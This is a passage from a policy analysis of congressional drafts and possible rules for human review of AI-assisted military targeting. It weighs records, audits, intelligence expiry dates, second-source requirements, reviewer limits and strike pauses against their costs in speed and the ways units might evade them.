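The House draft leaves most of the rules' content to the Pentagon. It calls for "appropriate" rules on auditing and realistic ones on overriding the software, and lets current operations continue while officials write them. Another section sets a goal of putting new AI models on Pentagon platforms within 30 days of their public release. If the Pentagon met that goal, reviewers might often judge a model's proposals before they had time to learn its typical mistakes.

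The Senate's version is more detailed. As Just Security describes it, commanders would have to be able to supervise, interrupt and end a system's use of force. Officials would sort systems into two tiers by risk, each with its own level of human judgement, and would keep a repository of failures. Operators would train to question and override the software's output. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision on "ultimate human responsibility".

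The Senate proposals concentrate on the final decision to use force. None of them limits the pace or scale of strikes or specifies how much time and information a reviewer needs. In Minab, the power to call off the missiles would have helped only if someone in the chain had known about the school.

These provisions were not law on 8 December 2026. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) bears that date and appears to be the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed, but Congress still had to pass it. Negotiators could also drop a provision that both earlier drafts contained. DeCamp (2026), in *Congress Expected To Remove US-Israeli Military Integration Provision From NDAA*, relays a Washington Post report that they were expected to do so with a measure on military cooperation with Israel. The drafts on AI targeting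 therefore show what legislators wanted but do not bind the Pentagon. Even if the House provision survived intact, the new policy would not be due until about the end of 2027.

The president could move faster. On 5 June he ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. No revised directive appears to be public.

### Eight possible rules

Some of the rules in the table have sponsors. Others follow from the failures in earlier strikes.

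| Rule | Where it comes from | Failure it addresses | Cost in speed | Easiest way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of how each target was nominated and checked | Bills by Senators Kelly and Gillibrand, House draft | Errors that nobody can trace | Almost none | Fill it with stock phrases |
| Separate assessment of deliberate and dynamic strikes | Follows from Odom's criticism of army divisions | Poor results hidden in a total | None before the strike | Change the label |
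| Random audits | Follows from the problem with target counts | Error rates that nobody measures | Small | Let the unit grade itself |
| Expiry date on target intelligence | Follows from the Minab strike | Entries that were once true | Small for planned targets | Put a new date on an old claim |
| Required second source | Reported Israeli practice before October 2023 | Trust in one false record or score | Minutes to days | Cite two copies of one report |
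| Limit on approvals per reviewer | Follows from the workload calculation | Reviews too short to find errors | Large during a surge | Count a whole base as one target |
| Authority to stop the queue | Partly in the Senate's training rules | Doubts that reach nobody with power | Hours at most | Punish people who use it |
| Mandatory pause after grave civilian harm | Follows from the Minab strike | Repetition of the same error | Potentially the largest | Delay confirming the harm |

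### Records and audits

Software can log each step as it happens, so keeping a record takes almost no time. Senator Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for the most consequential uses of AI. According to Just Security, the bills give little guidance on what information to keep.

A useful record of the building in Minab would have shown who or what first proposed it as a target, which database entry the proposal relied on, and when anyone had last observed the site. It would also have shown whether anyone had requested vetting, which warnings had appeared, and who had set them aside. Outsiders were still asking most of these questions nine months after the strike. Congress could have put them to the Pentagon within days if it had known the record existed.

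The log should be automatic, and the unit that chose the target should not be able to edit it. If officers have to write a justification for each check, they may paste in the same sentence every time. They could also have a language model write a different, plausible sentence for each target, which would be harder to spot and no more informative.

These records would also let commands assess deliberate and dynamic strikes separately, which Mark Odom found army divisions don't do. Commands could also sort strikes by the time between first nomination and approval. A unit could still call a long-considered strike urgent, as Task Force 9 allegedly did at the Tabqa dam, but it couldn't change the recorded time.

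Audits would be most valuable before a war. Suppose 68 entries on a list of 1,000 are out of date, as in the earlier example of a seven-year-old list. Thoroughly rechecking 50 entries chosen at random would have about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. At two hours each, that would take 100 hours. If only seven of the 68 are now schools or clinics, the same sample would have just a 30 percent chance of including one of them. The audit would therefore be a poor way to find a particular school, but it would probably reveal that the list was unreliable, and the commander could then order a full recheck.

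The auditors should come from outside the unit. They could also plant false targets in the queue and count how many are caught by reviewers given more or less time.

### Limits on what enters the plan

The American military already has weaker forms of an expiry date. The method for estimating civilian harm limits the age of imagery. Before the Iran war, the target-development platform reportedly showed staff warnings about old intelligence, but commanders could approve the targets anyway. With a real expiry date, a target would drop off the approved list until someone rechecked it or a named senior officer accepted the risk in writing.

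The expiry period for a database entry should run from the last observation of the site, not from the last edit to the entry. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019 without correcting the database, and each review could have kept the false entry valid for another year.

Rechecking every target on the same schedule would waste effort. At two hours each, rechecking 1,000 sites every three months would take 8,000 hours a year. If 200 of them are in towns and the rest are isolated, a command could recheck the 200 every three months and the others every two years, which would take 2,400 hours a year. The command would still have recent information on the sites where a mistake is most likely to kill civilians, for less than a third of the work.

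A second-source rule addresses a different weakness, which is relying on a single report or score to justify a target. The Israeli military reportedly had such a rule before October 2023 and then relaxed it. NATO's doctrine sets no minimum number of sources.

The hard part is deciding which sources are independent, since a second document may only repeat the first, as happened before the Belgrade bombing. The rule would have to count original observations, such as a photograph and an intercepted call. Software could help by tracing each claim back to the first report. A second sensor might confirm a vehicle watched by a drone within minutes. If software has scored a man as a militant, finding independent evidence of his role could take days, but a single source is also least trustworthy for this kind of target.

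A limit on approvals is simpler to check but easier to set badly. Suppose a reviewer may approve at most 16 targets in an eight-hour shift. If staff treat a whole base as one target, a single approval could cover the barracks, the depot and a school that used to be part of the compound. The limit should count buildings instead. It should not count rejections, because reviewers might then approve doubtful targets to avoid wasting part of their allowance.

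Any figure, including 16, would be a guess until there are results from planted errors. A generous one could make hasty reviews look officially acceptable, and a tired reviewer might treat it as a quota.

### Stopping a list that is already moving

The legal duty to cancel a mistaken attack applies only to that attack. If a reviewer finds a third outdated folder from the same region, the next fifty may be outdated too. Authority to stop the queue would let the reviewer hold the whole group while someone looks for a common cause. The Senate draft would train operators to override a system's output, which is useful but might help with only one recommendation at a time.

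The hold could lapse after two hours unless a more senior officer extended it. With 20 reviewers each needing two hours per target, even a complete two-hour stop would delay only 20 reviews. The greater risk is to the person who stops the queue and turns out to be wrong. A formal right to stop strikes would change little if officers expected using it to damage their careers, and the Pentagon's cuts to its civilian-harm staff have removed some of the people most likely to use it.

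A mandatory pause would apply after something has gone wrong. The restrictions on bombing Baghdad after the 1991 strike on the Amiriyah shelter are a rough precedent. The pause need not stop a war. After Minab, commanders could have kept striking missile launchers while holding each remaining planned target that carried a warning about old intelligence until someone had rechecked it.

If the pause begins only when the military confirms that it killed many civilians, a command can avoid it by investigating slowly or not at all. But if any public report is enough, an enemy can force a pause by inventing a massacre. A better trigger might be a credible report that matches the time and place of one of the force's own strikes, since the command has those details from the start.

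### Would limits help a faster enemy?

The military objection is that an enemy who ignores such limits will find and hit targets first. A missile launcher that survives because a reviewer has used up the day's approvals may kill more people than a mistaken strike would have. Basumallik and colleagues cite the phrase "speed wins", from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, as a sign of how the Pentagon will weigh speed against safety. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight", but he worries that officials will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves.

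Bender's concern is fairly easy to address. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could let detailed rules expire after a year or two unless it renewed them. Limits on reviewers could also change whenever an audit showed that people and software were catching more errors.

The objection about a faster enemy is strong against a single limit for every target, but much weaker if limits vary by target. Striking a launcher that is preparing to fire might require only a current image, a quick check of the no-strike list and one officer's approval. Striking a warehouse in a town could require recent observation, two sources and a full review. Both chambers' drafts already have officials sort AI systems into categories, but one category per system is too coarse for this purpose because the same software may nominate both kinds of target.

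Even a demanding limit would have been practical in a campaign like the one against Iran. That campaign averaged about 342 targets a day, so two hours of review for each would have taken about 29 reviewers on duty at any time. The first day was far busier, but commanders had months to prepare for it. Some officers expect 10,000 targets a day in a war with China, and the same standard would then take more than 800 reviewers on duty at any time. Commanders would have good reason to review a warship in open water for only minutes and keep the two-hour review for buildings near homes.

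Varying the limits would tempt units to declare targets urgent to avoid the slow review. Commands could record each such claim with its reason and audit those strikes more often than others. At Tabqa, an auditor could have checked the claim of urgency just by asking when the task force first consulted engineers about bombing the dam.
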